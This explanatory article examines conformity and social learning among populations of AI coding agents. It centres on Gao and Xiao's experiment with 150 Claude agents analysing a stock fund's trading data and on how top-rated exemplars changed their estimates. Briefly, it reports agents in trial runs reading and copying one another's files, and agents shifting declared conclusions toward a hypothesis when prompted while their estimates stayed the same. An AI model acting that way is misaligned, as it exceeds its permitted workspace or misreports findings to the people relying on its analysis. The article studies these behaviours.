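# Social learning and conformity among populations of AI agents

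## What do social learning and conformity mean for AI agents?

Social learning means picking up a behaviour from others rather than working it out alone. Biologists and psychologists have studied it for decades in people, fish, birds and apes, and researchers now also look for it in groups of language models. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 coding agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had changed. The agents worked alone, revised their reports after written reviews, and then read the five top-rated reports. By the end, 136 of the 150 had switched to a different measure of volume.

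That could be learning. It could also be falling in line, and the number of switches does not settle which.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop without a person directing each step. In each pass, it reads, acts with tools such as a code interpreter, and takes in the result. A population is many agents working on the same task, at once or one after another. An exemplar is a finished piece of work shown to an agent as an example, usually because reviewers rated it highly.

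*Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition of social learning that covers learning from another individual or from its products. Products matter a great deal for agents, which can read one another's reports and code without interacting directly. In a trial run without barriers between agents, Gao and Xiao noticed that they could look at one another's work through the file system. For an agent, then, social learning is any change in its behavior caused by what others did, said or achieved. The change may not be an improvement, since Kendal and colleagues stress that copying others does not guarantee success.

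Conformity is narrower than social learning. It means moving towards what others do because they do it, whether or not it is better. Success-biased copying is a preference for copying those whose results are better, or appear to be. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* writes such rules as probabilities over whom to copy. Suppose an agent can copy one of five others, of whom three use method A and two use method B, and the best score belongs to a user of B. Random copying picks each of the five with probability 1/5, so it leads to A 60% of the time. Copying only from the majority always leads to A, and copying only the top scorer always leads to B.

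Real copying is rarely that strict, so biologists test for conformity by comparing proportions. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* explains that if 70% of a group does something, a newcomer's copying is conformist only when the newcomer is more than 70% likely to do the same, because random copying would already produce a 70% chance.

### What research on people contributed

Many conformity tests for language models are based on the line experiments of the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated one real subject among confederates and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. In 12 of 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. People who match such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects who faced a group accepted its wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. The error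 rate rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, after which further opponents added little. Subjects who had one truthful partner erred a quarter as often as those who faced a unanimous group.

The finding has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. Popular accounts tend to leave out that about a quarter of Asch's subjects never yielded and that, as *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out, roughly two thirds of the responses under pressure were independent.

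Asch also interviewed his subjects, and those who yielded gave different reasons. Some had concluded that the group must be right, while others went along to avoid spoiling his results. Psychologists now distinguish informational conformity, treating other people's answers as evidence, from normative conformity, going along to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tested six language models for the same split and found that in four of them conformity tended to rise when votes were public. This behavioural result leaves open whether anything in a model corresponds to a wish for approval.

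Researchers have also studied whom people copy and when. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, count at least 26 documented strategies. People copy more when they are uncertain, or when finding out for themselves would be difficult or risky. They also copy successful people, sometimes on matters far from what those people succeeded at. Kendal and colleagues mention Fijian villagers who trust a good yam grower's advice on medicinal plants. AI agents given a highly rated report as an example could make a similar mistake, because the report may have earned its rating through careful code and the agents may copy its doubtful choice of measure too. Copying the successful seems to work best when combined with independent effort. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes a tournament between learning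 strategies in which most of the winners mixed success-biased copying with individual learning.

### Four things an agent may see

The least an agent can see of a peer is its answer. This is Asch's situation, and it allows an exact measure. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) first records which questions a model gets right alone, then shows it a majority that gives a wrong answer:

conformity rate = (trials on which the model drops its right answer for the majority's wrong one) ÷ (trials on questions it had solved alone)

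The denominator excludes questions the model could not answer correctly to begin with, so the measure doesn't count ignorance as conformity. However, it captures only harmful conformity and misses cases where a model adopts a right answer just because its peers gave it.

Agents can also learn each other's answers through conversation. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave dissenting agents a private belief and had them follow a group discussion. Deleting the sentence that described the others as supportive lowered conformity by only 3.2 percentage points on average across eight models, and deleting the instruction to fit in lowered it by 14 points. Conformity still appeared with both deleted, so most of the effect came from watching the others talk.

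From a count or rating, an agent can learn that 40 others chose an option or that reviewers gave it 9 out of 10, but not why. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites earlier work in which popularity cues swayed language models that acted as judges or recommended products. With counts, each agent's choice can also change the number the next agent sees, which is how a cascade starts.

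A written critique is about the agent's own work and may point out a real flaw. Different agents get different critiques, so the critiques don't push them all towards one method.

A full worked example gives an agent the most information. It contains an answer, the method behind it, the reasons for that method and sometimes the code. If the agent knows that reviewers chose the example for its score, it also conveys a rating. When an agent revises its work after reading one, it is hard to tell which part caused the change, because an agent persuaded by the argument may submit the same revision as one impressed by the score.

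### The influence runs through text

None of these exposures changes the model itself. A language model's behaviour depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the numbers set by training, which stay fixed while agents like these work. In symbols, the model draws its output from a distribution P(output | text, weights), and a critique or an exemplar changes only the text. Gao and Xiao used the same two models throughout, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

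"Learning" therefore slightly overstates what happens. A model with fixed weights starts each new run from the same place, unless the text it reads includes the exemplar or some record of what it learned. People can carry such lessons into new tasks without a written record. In one of Schultner and colleagues' experiments, participants who had found the majority a good guide to reward followed it at the first chance in a new choice 92% of the time, compared with 30% for those who had found it a bad guide.

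The effect of an example is easier to test on a model than on a person. A person can't unsee the example, but anyone with access to the model can run it with and without the example as often as the budget allows.

### Why agreement alone proves nothing

If 45 of 50 agents end up with the same method, they may have copied one another, each may have weighed the options and found the better one, or they may share a model that favors it. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 50 Opus agents measured market efficiency with the variance ratio, a test of whether prices move like a random walk. Each agent worked in isolation and could not have copied another, so their unanimity reflected a preference built into the model.

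How strongly agreement among agents supports an answer depends on why they agree. According to *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*, following a majority works well provided that its members decide independently and do better than chance. Suppose each agent is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers. A majority of 25 independent agents is right about 85% of the time, but if 24 of them copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Sharing a model has a similar effect even without contact between the agents, because their errors tend to coincide.

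Biologists have run into the same difficulty. Many studies treated an S-shaped curve, in which a behaviour spreads disproportionately once it is common, as a sign of conformist copying. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* disputes this inference because other habits, such as copying a few prominent individuals, can complicate the group pattern. Researchers therefore need records of what each individual did.

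Comparing three conditions would help a lot in studying social learning and conformity in AI agents. In the first, agents work alone, which gives the independent baseline. In the second, agents see an example that uses a better method than their own. In the third, they see an example that uses a worse method but looks just as polished and is rated just as highly.

| Why the agents agree | Working alone | After a better example | After a worse example |
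|---|---|---|---|
| They share a model's habit | Agree already, on a good or bad method | Mostly stay | Mostly stay |
| They copy | Vary | Move to it | Move to it |
| They judge the methods | Favour the better method if they can find it | Move to it | Stay |

This design needs the worse example to distinguish an agent that recognises a better method from one that imitates whatever it reads. Gao and Xiao included a baseline and a condition with exposure to top-rated work, but no condition with deliberately worse examples.

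Real populations will be mixtures, and the design has two practical problems. The model samples its output partly at random, so an agent's second attempt may differ from its first even if it has read nothing new. Some agents should therefore revise without any new text, for comparison. Someone also has to know which method is worse, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a question like "did trading volume change?", where counting shares and counting dollars are both defensible.

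### Measuring how far agents agree

When answers are numbers, a common measure of disagreement is the interquartile range, or IQR: the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile of the estimates, which is the width of the middle half. Imagine eight agents that estimate the yearly growth of trading volume in per cent. Four count shares and get −7, −6, −4 and −3. Four count dollars and get 4, 5, 7 and 8. To find the IQR, sort all eight and take the midpoint of each half. The lower half has its midpoint between −6 and −4, at −5, and the upper half between 5 and 7, at 6. The IQR is 6 − (−5) = 11 percentage points. (Software packages place the quartiles of small sets slightly differently.)

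Now let the agents read some exemplars and revise:

| | Counting shares | Counting dollars | IQR, shares | IQR, dollars | IQR, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −7, −6, −4, −3 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| After | −5.1, −5.0, −5.0, −4.9 | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 |

Agents within each cluster now almost agree, but the pooled IQR has not changed because it measures the gap between the clusters. Gao and Xiao's volume estimates show the same pattern, with a pooled IQR of 10.69 percentage points both before and after the exemplars. The pooled IQR would also stay at 11 if every agent that counted shares switched to counting dollars, and vice versa. So the IQR can stay the same even if every agent changes its method.

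The pooled IQR can also mislead in the other direction. If three of the four agents counting shares switch to counting dollars and report figures close to 6, while the fourth stays at −5, the pooled IQR falls from 11 to about 0.2. The dissenter's figure lies outside the middle half, so it doesn't affect the IQR, even if counting shares was the better choice.

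## How alike are agents before they see one another's work?

The eight agents in that example are invented, but Gao and Xiao found the same split between counting shares and counting dollars among 150 agents that had not yet seen one another's work. What those agents did later, after written reviews and top-rated reports, is hard to interpret without this starting point.

### The experiment

Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on a 2024 study of human researchers, in which Albert Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 research teams the same record of futures trades and the same six hypotheses to test. Standard error is the uncertainty that comes from chance in the data. Menkveld and colleagues coined "nonstandard error" for the spread in results that comes from analysts' differing choices, and found that the two were similar in size.

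Gao and Xiao replaced the teams with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One hundred agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on the more expensive Opus 4.6. Each received the same instructions and the same data, more than 7 billion rows covering every trade and quote from January 2015 to December 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. For each hypothesis, the agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average yearly change, test whether that change differed from zero, and write up the result. The median agent took 53 minutes and cost $3.17. In a follow-up paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) add that they launched 153 agents, of which two ran out of budget and one produced nothing.

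Gao and Xiao sealed each agent in its own software container because agents in the trial runs had looked at one another's files and, according to the follow-up paper, copied other agents' output.

### Six questions about one fund

Every hypothesis states that something about trading in SPY did not change over the ten years.

- Market efficiency: if prices already reflect what traders know, they follow a random walk, and past moves do not help to predict the next one. The question is whether SPY came closer to that ideal or moved away from it.
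- Quoted spread: the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell and the highest at which anyone offers to buy.
- Realized spread: what the trader who posted the offer keeps as gross profit, judged by where the price stands some time after the trade.
- Trading volume: how much of the fund changes hands in a day.
- Intraday volatility: how widely the price swings within a day.
- Price impact: how far trades push the price.

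The agents reported their results in different units, so Gao and Xiao had another Opus agent read each agent's code and convert every estimate to a yearly percentage of the measure's average level. The last column below shows the share of the variance in these estimates that each choice accounts for when the agents are grouped by that choice alone.

| Hypothesis | Median (% a year) | IQR (percentage points) | Choice that explains most |
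|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values (16.5%) |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithm or plain value (88.2%) |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades (14.5%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95.4%) |
| Intraday volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithm or plain value (20.5%) |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure of impact (62.3%) |

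Agents agreed most on the quoted spread, which the instructions had defined. All 150 found that it had narrowed, and in the raw data it did fall, from about 0.49 to 0.28 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Their results still differed, mostly because some agents fitted the trend to the spread itself and others to its logarithm.

The instructions described price impact only loosely, and the agents measured it in three ways. The 84 that measured price moves around individual trades found a median fall of 13% a year. Another 60 used the Amihud ratio, which divides the size of a price move by the dollars traded, and found a fall of under 3%. Six estimated Kyle's lambda, the slope of price changes against net buying, and found a median rise of 3%.

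The last two columns are both useful, as volatility shows. The choice of logarithm explains only a fifth of the variance, yet estimates from agents that made the same choice had an IQR of at most 0.12 points. This is probably because of a few far-off estimates, which increase the variance but barely affect the IQR.

### Why volume both rose and fell

Ninety agents measured dollar volume and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty measured share volume and found a decline of about 4.6%. The IQRs within the two groups were only 0.25 and 0.11 points. As in the invented example, the pooled IQR of 10.69 is the gap between the groups.

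Both camps are right. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price. Suppose that 100 million shares change hands daily at $200, and years later 70 million do at $400. Share volume has fallen by 30%, while dollar volume has risen from $20 billion to $28 billion, or by 40%. In yearly rates, approximately:

growth of dollar volume ≈ growth of share volume + growth of the price

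Gao and Xiao attribute the gap to SPY's price, which they say roughly doubled over the period. Doubling in ten years would add only about 7 points a year, so a gap of 10.7 points implies that the price rose by rather more than that. Their explanation still holds. One measure tracks money and the other tracks trading activity, and the instructions didn't specify which to use.

All 150 volume estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, but some were positive and others negative, so a reader with only one of these reports would have had no warning that other agents found the opposite. Each estimate's standard error reflects chance in the data but not the choice of measure. Across the six hypotheses, the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was 0.6 to 15 times the median agent's standard error.

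The same kind of reversal can occur within a single measure. Autocorrelation, a common test of market efficiency, is the correlation between one price move and the next, and it is zero for a random walk. If it moves from −0.02 to −0.04, an agent that tracks the signed value reports a fall, while one that tracks the distance from zero reports a rise. Among the agents that used autocorrelation, this choice moved the median reported change from −0.6% to +1.6% a year.

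### Each model has its own habits

Of the 100 Sonnet agents, 87 measured market efficiency by autocorrelation. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio instead:

variance ratio = (variance of price moves over *q* periods) ÷ (*q* × variance of moves over one period)

Finance researchers accept both the ratio and the autocorrelation. The ratio is 1 for a random walk. With *q* = 2 it equals one plus the autocorrelation, so the two measures carry the same information. Over longer spans, the ratio also reflects correlations between moves further apart.

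The models also differed in other choices. For the quoted spread, 86% of Opus agents took logarithms, compared with 10% of Sonnet agents. For volume, 80% of Opus agents used dollars, while Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares. The two models' estimates differed by more than chance would explain on all six hypotheses.

The follow-up paper goes further and attributes much of the variation in results to differences between models. The variance figures in the original paper do not support this very well. The model an agent ran on explains 45% of the variance in the quoted spread, but only 13% in market efficiency, 8.5% in volume and 2% in the realized spread. Two runs of Sonnet were as likely to disagree about volume as to agree.

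To test whether these patterns were specific to Anthropic's models, Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and completed 35 runs. Where the question was clear, the two companies' agents gave nearly the same answer. The median trend in the quoted spread was −6.17% a year for Codex and −6.21% for Claude. On volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured shares, and the IQR was 1.69 points. The one that measured dollars found growth of 5.8%, close to the results of the Claude agents that measured dollars. A researcher who had run only Codex would have concluded that volume fell and that analysts hardly disagree about it.

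### One method that every agent shared

Despite these differences, all 150 Claude agents estimated change over time by fitting a linear trend with ordinary least squares, the standard method for drawing the best straight line through data. Among Menkveld's human teams, only about 35% did so for market efficiency, the one hypothesis that the two studies share. Another 58% averaged the percentage changes from each period to the next.

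The missing method, averaging relative changes, has a known flaw. If volume goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, the changes are −50% and +100%, which average to +25% per period, while a straight line fitted to the three points is flat. Agents that agree on fitting a trend may therefore be avoiding a mistake, but they may also lack knowledge people have that makes another method suitable.

Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions contributed. They prescribed no method, but they asked for "the average per-year change in percentage points" and showed a sample answer that reported a steady annual decline. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) partly tested this in *AI “Errors”* by running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 158 times on the original futures task, with the same project materials the human teams had received. For both hypotheses whose choices they list in full, all 158 runs fitted a trend, compared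 with 35% or 36% of the teams. So wording alone cannot explain the gap between agents and people, though models may follow such wording more literally.

### Are agents narrower than people?

GPT-5.2's runs were clearly alike in their choice of methods. When testing market efficiency, 34% of the human teams trimmed or capped extreme values and 24% dropped the opening or closing minutes of trading, but none of the 158 runs did either. This comparison is a little unfair because the data were confidential, and the model wrote its code from a description of them, revising it only when it failed or left results incomplete. The model therefore had little chance to notice outliers. But Gao and Xiao's agents could look at all their data, and 85% of them also left outliers alone.

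A narrow range of analytic choices did not always produce a narrow range of estimates. In the estimates Huang and colleagues reported, the interquartile range was smaller for the model's runs than for the teams on three hypotheses, equal on one and larger on two. For the share of client trades made through market orders, it was 4.1 points among the runs and 0.8 among the teams. The runs varied less than the teams on all six hypotheses only after the researchers matched every analysis to its nearest equivalent on a common grid of choices and recomputed the estimates.

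This counts against the idea in Gao and Xiao's first paper that disagreement among agents sets a lower bound on disagreement among people. They reason that whatever divides agents with the same training should divide people too. But people may settle a point by convention that a model leaves to chance, and on two of Huang and colleagues' six hypotheses, the model's runs varied more than people did.

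A study outside finance found even less sign of narrowing. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, took up a question that 73 human teams had already studied, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code, now on Opus 4.7, and Codex, on GPT-5.5, 20 times each and drew 20 of the human teams at random for comparison. The Claude Code runs fitted 1,058 statistical models in total, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. To compare the analyses, the researchers recorded 174 yes-or-no decisions for every statistical model and computed a similarity score for each pair:

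similarity = (choices that both made) ÷ (choices that at least one made)

The median was 0.70 for Codex's models and about 0.45 for both Claude Code's models and the human teams' models, so by this measure Claude Code's were about as varied as people's.

The score has a weakness as evidence about a population of agents because it compares all the models a group fitted, including those from the same run. One agent that tries 50 variations therefore raises its group's score even if all 20 agents start from the same idea. The agents' analyses were also alike in some ways. Only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs included Eastern European countries, compared with 25% of the human teams. The largest set of identical human models had three members, whereas the agents produced sets of 17 and 18, mostly by repeating checks on one preferred analysis.

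Agents might also narrow research earlier, when choosing what to study. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) gave agents seed papers from a range of fields, had them propose research ideas, and compared these with papers by human authors. The agents' ideas were coherent and grounded in the literature but did not appear to broaden the range of research much. This finding concerns only topics, and agents that propose similar studies could still disagree about how to analyse them.

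### Does a precise question remove the disagreement?

Agents can reach different results even when told exactly what to estimate, so vague wording may not fully explain the split over volume. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified what to estimate for three datasets: red cards in soccer, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. They ran agents 4,946 times on four language models and kept the 3,303 runs that passed an audit by another AI system. Among these, estimates of how watching television news relates to people's political consistency ranged from negative to positive. The agents had chosen different control variables, regression methods and election years to combine.

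Some of the spread in that study was deliberate, because Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of runs in which agents declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

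Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs, compared with 26% to 48% of the runs from each of the other models. Its own runs may have been better, or it may have favoured runs that shared its habits.

A prompt can change what agents conclude while barely changing their estimates. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to select the results closest to the hypothesis, the share of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, though the distribution of estimates was almost the same. For Codex, the share rose only from 15% to 25%.

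### What a claim of convergence has to allow for

Agreement that existed at the start cannot count as convergence. Opus agents were already unanimous on the variance ratio, so exemplars could not have made them agree more. Codex agents disagreed very little about volume, so exemplars could have reduced their disagreement only slightly. An experiment on either group could show little effect from exemplars simply because the agents already tended to make the same choice on the question it tested.

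The mix of models matters just as much. Since 40 of the 50 Opus agents counted dollars, both the 25th and the 75th percentile of an all-Opus population would fall among the agents that counted dollars, and its IQR for volume should be a small fraction of 10.69. The Sonnet agents split evenly, so an all-Sonnet population would show nearly the full gap. Changing the proportions of models between two rounds could therefore produce apparent convergence even if no agent learned anything. A sound comparison follows the same agents, analyzes each model separately, and keeps the wording of the task as constant as possible, because Bertran and colleagues shifted conclusions considerably by changing it.

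How alike agents appear also depends on whether one compares their estimates, methods or conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues saw conclusions change while the estimates did not. Methods are best identified from the code, because *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which maps the choices in a large collection of agent analyses, found measurable gaps between what the code did and what the accompanying text described. Gao and Xiao classified their agents' methods from code.

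How much a later loss of variety would matter depends on how useful the variety was. Gao and Xiao interpret it as uncertainty that the models learned from the research literature, so that repeated runs sample the methods researchers consider defensible. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) proposes that agents reanalyse published studies under other reasonable choices, so that readers can compare the published conclusions with the whole range. The baseline only partly supports this use. The runs revealed that "trading volume" has two meanings, which readers could not have learned from a single report. But no Opus agent used autocorrelation, which 37% of human teams used. A sample with gaps like that can reveal a disagreement, but it cannot show how common each view is among researchers.

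## What changes when agents are shown the top-rated work?

After each of the 150 agents had submitted a report, Gao and Xiao had the agents revise their reports twice, first after receiving written reviews and then after reading the five top-rated reports. Both times the agents could rerun the whole analysis on the trading data as well as edit their text. The median agent spent 27 minutes on the first revision and 25 on the second, each about half as long as on the original report. The two rounds cost $924 in total.

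### Reviews moved agents in different directions

Two AI reviewers, one running on Sonnet and one on Opus, read each report. They scored the whole report and each of its six answers from 0 to 10 and added written comments. According to the instructions printed in Gao and Xiao's follow-up paper, the reviewers were to identify "central weaknesses in the chosen econometric strategy" and explain why the proposed revisions mattered. A reviewer with those instructions will nearly always find something to object to. Each agent then received its two reviews, its old report, results and code, and a request to submit a revised version.

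Gao and Xiao found that after agents saw the top-rated work, 42% changed the name of their measure, 29% changed their statistical model, and 44% moved their estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. The 42% probably overstates the change in method, because agents typed the name of each measure into a results file and could rename a measure without changing the code behind it. The movement in the estimates is stronger evidence that agents changed their analysis.

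Yet the spread of the estimates hardly changed. Their interquartile range changed by 1% or less on four of the six hypotheses, and grew by 5% for the realized spread and 11% for market efficiency.

The changes had no common direction. On market efficiency, 39% of agents moved towards the median of all agents and 43% moved away from it. On volume, the figures were 41% and 40%. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away, so if anything the reviews pushed the estimates slightly apart. This makes sense because every agent read different comments.

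Gao and Xiao suspect that human researchers judge whether a comment has merit and adjust their analysis accordingly, while agents take any comment as a reason to start over. The experiment can't confirm this. All 150 agents received reviews, so nobody knows how many would have switched measures if they had only been asked to revise.

The interquartile range also doesn't capture some of the improvements a review can prompt. For example, an agent that corrects a faulty standard error improves its report without changing its estimate.

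### Five reports for everyone

For the second revision, Gao and Xiao gave every agent the same five reports, the ones reviewers had rated highest. The reports were anonymous and included their tables of results but not their code. At the same time, they told the agents that these reports had received the highest average ratings and asked them to read all five and submit another revised version.

The table gives the interquartile range (IQR) of all 150 estimates in each round, in percentage points a year.

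| Hypothesis | Working alone | After reviews | After exemplars | Change, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | +134% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | −98% |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | −43% |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | 0% |
| Intraday volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | +78% |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | −80% |

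The agents came much closer together on the quoted spread and price impact, and somewhat closer on the realized spread. The range for volume did not change, because agents switched measures in both directions and both measures stayed in use. On market efficiency and volatility, the agents ended up further apart than when they had worked alone.

Gao and Xiao checked these changes with a bootstrap, redrawing the agents at random from the original set 2,000 times to see how much the results depend on which agents were included. The falls for the quoted spread and price impact hold up well, as does the rise for volatility. The fall for the realized spread could be chance (p ≈ 0.075). All the agents read the same five exemplar reports, so the bootstrap does not measure how the results would change with a different five.

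There was also no group that revised a second time without exemplars. The review round partly makes up for this, because agents could revise then too and the spread did not change, so repeated revision alone probably didn't cause the large falls that followed. A control group would still be better, since it would also show how much agents drift on a third attempt. The 35 Codex runs that Gao and Xiao added in the follow-up paper ended after the first round, so they don't help with this. It is also unknown whether another company's agents would react to exemplars in the same way.

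### What the 80–99% figure covers

In the abstract of their first paper, Gao and Xiao report that exemplars cut the interquartile range by 80–99% "within *converging* measure families". A measure family is a group of analyses that use the same quantity to stand for a concept, such as all analyses that measure volume in dollars. The claim covers only families whose estimates converged, so it excludes the variance ratio, whose range almost quadrupled, and the realized spread, whose range fell by 43%.

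The 80% at the bottom of the range is the pooled fall for price impact, so it does not describe a single family either. The fall happened largely because agents switched from one family to another.

In the abstract of their follow-up paper, Gao and Xiao omit the qualification and write that exposure to the top-rated reports collapses the agents' dispersion, although they acknowledge in a figure caption that the pooled range moved in both directions. The claim that agents agree once they have seen good work is wrong for three of the six questions.

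### Closer estimates and changed measures

Agents can come to agree without changing what they measure. The quoted spread is the clearest case, because all 150 agents measured the same thing and had differed mostly over whether to take logarithms. After they saw the exemplars, the middle half of their estimates spanned only 0.008 percentage points (the IQR).

Gao and Xiao call this tightening, but the agents may simply have matched one another on smaller choices rather than calculated more carefully. Among the 87 agents that first tested market efficiency by autocorrelation, the IQR was 2.74 points. Within groups of these agents that also made the same choices between signed and absolute values and between one-minute and five-minute price moves, it was only 0.02 to 0.34. After seeing the exemplars, the agents still using autocorrelation had an IQR of 0.13, about what one would expect if they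 now agreed on these details too.

The other way agents come to agree is through migration, in which they drop their measure for one they have seen in an exemplar. Gao and Xiao found that 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, while all 63 that already used the variance ratio kept it.

Agents converged even more completely on one method for price impact. Four of the five exemplars measured how far prices moved around individual trades, and one used the Amihud ratio. All 84 agents that had measured individual trades kept that method, and 58 of the 60 that had used the Amihud ratio switched to it. The method's final share was 99%, so the six agents that had estimated Kyle's lambda must have switched too.

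These moves explain nearly all of the 80% fall in the IQR, because they closed the gap between the two families of estimates. Estimates based on individual trades converged only a little. The 84 agents that started with that approach had an IQR of 2.59 points before they saw anyone else's work, and the whole population had an IQR of 2.09 points at the end.

Agents also copied additions to a method while keeping the same measure. When estimating the trend in volatility, 1% of agents made a special allowance for 2020 and 2022 before seeing the exemplars, and 96% did afterward.

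### The same family with different members

Migration complicates any figure about a family, because the family may not contain the same agents at the end as at the start. The next table therefore separates "stayers", the agents that used the same measure in the first and last rounds, from the rest.

| Family | Agents, first → last | IQR of all members | Stayers | IQR of stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
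| Autocorrelation | 87 → 25 | 2.74 → 0.13 | 25 | 7.16 → 0.13 |
| Variance ratio | 63 → 125 | 1.45 → 5.51 | 63 | 1.45 → 2.50 |
| Dollar volume | 90 → 45 | 0.25 → 0.007 | 4 | 0.49 → 1.21 |
| Share volume | 60 → 88 | 0.11 → 0.001 | 10 | 0.007 → 0.007 |

The range for dollar volume fell by 97%, but 41 of the 45 agents that counted dollars at the end had counted shares at the start. Similarly, 78 of the 88 that counted shares at the end had started with dollars. The falls of 97% and 99% therefore compare one set of agents with a mostly different set. Among the four agents that counted dollars both times, the estimates spread out, and among the ten that counted shares both times, nothing changed. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, as Gao and Xiao acknowledge, but they don't show individual agents tightening their estimates.

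The falls for volume are also tiny beside the gap of more than ten points between the two camps, which remained.

Agents that add up the same trades and fit the same line will get the same answer, so an IQR of 0.001 among 88 agents does not prove that they copied the exemplars' numbers. But the exemplars included results, so an agent could have checked its own work against them and kept adjusting it until the results agreed.

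The best evidence of convergence comes from the 25 agents that used autocorrelation throughout. Their IQR fell from 7.16 to 0.13, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). But before seeing the exemplars, these agents had disagreed far more than the 87 autocorrelation agents as a whole, so they had more room to converge. They also kept using autocorrelation after reading five top-rated reports, when most of the others gave it up, so they are a poor guide to how the others would have behaved.

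### How exemplars drove agents apart

The choice between signed and absolute values, on which the agents that used autocorrelation disagreed, also matters for the variance ratio. Suppose the ratio moves from 0.98 to 1.02 over ten years. An agent that uses the signed deviation from 1 reports a rise from −0.02 to +0.02, while an agent that uses the absolute deviation reports no change, because it is 0.02 at both ends.

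Two of the five exemplars used the signed deviation and found a rising trend. When the autocorrelation agents moved to the variance ratio, some used the signed version, which gave a trend of about +5.5% a year, and others used the absolute one, which gave a trend close to zero. More agents now used the variance ratio, and they disagreed more about the result. The newcomers caused only part of this increase in disagreement. Estimates from the 63 agents that had used the ratio from the start also became more spread out, with the IQR rising from 1.45 to 2.50, though that rise could be chance (p = 0.09).

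After agents saw the top-rated work, the share using the most popular measure of market efficiency rose from 58% to 83%, but the range of their answers more than doubled. Counting only how many agents used each family of measures would have suggested that agreement was growing.

On volatility, the trouble came from the year dummies that agents used to allow for 2020 and 2022. A dummy is a variable that equals 1 in one year and 0 in every other. It gives that year its own level in the regression, so the year no longer affects the trend. If volatility were 10 in every year from 2015 to 2024, except for 30 in 2020 and 20 in 2022, a straight line through all ten values would rise by about 0.42 a year, or 3.3% of the average level, because both high years fall in the second half of the period. With a dummy for each of those two years, the line would fit the eight equal values and be flat.

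The agents' real estimates changed in a similar way. In the first round, their median was a rise of 3.08% a year. After nearly all of them had added dummies to take out two turbulent years, the median was 0.21% among agents that fitted the trend to plain values and 1.18% among those that used logarithms. Estimates within each group agreed to within 0.02 percentage points, but the dummies had widened the gap between the groups from roughly half a point before the exemplars to almost a full point. Taking out the two years presumably affected the groups differently because plain values give the most weight to the largest swings, while logarithms treat equal proportional changes alike.

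The population adopted one addition from the exemplars and, as a result, went from reporting a clear rise in volatility to reporting a slight one. This change arguably matters more than the size of the gap. If the two groups had shifted by the same amount, the interquartile range would not have shown the change at all.

Agents copied only some of the choices in the top-rated reports. Nearly all of them adopted the dummy variables, but they remained split between plain values and logarithms. The autocorrelation agents adopted the variance ratio but disagreed on whether to keep its sign. Partial copying can produce combinations that no exemplar contained, whereas an agent that copied one exemplar completely would at least have reached one of the five published answers.

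This also suggests that exemplars bring estimates together when they agree on the choice that most divides agents. On price impact, agents mainly disagreed about which measure to use, and four of the five exemplars used the same one. On volume, the exemplars were split. On volatility, the exemplars led agents to agree about the dummies, but agents still disagreed about logarithms, and that disagreement mattered more once they agreed about the dummies.

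### How human teams responded to the same kind of feedback

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) took their 164 human teams through four similar stages in the first half of 2021. The teams had more than two months for their first analysis. They then received comments from two of the study's 34 reviewers, most of them senior academics, and had about three weeks to revise. Next, they saw the five best-rated papers, with the names removed, and had another three weeks. In the last stage, they could submit any final estimate without code to produce it, so a team could adopt the result of a method it considered better but couldn't program.

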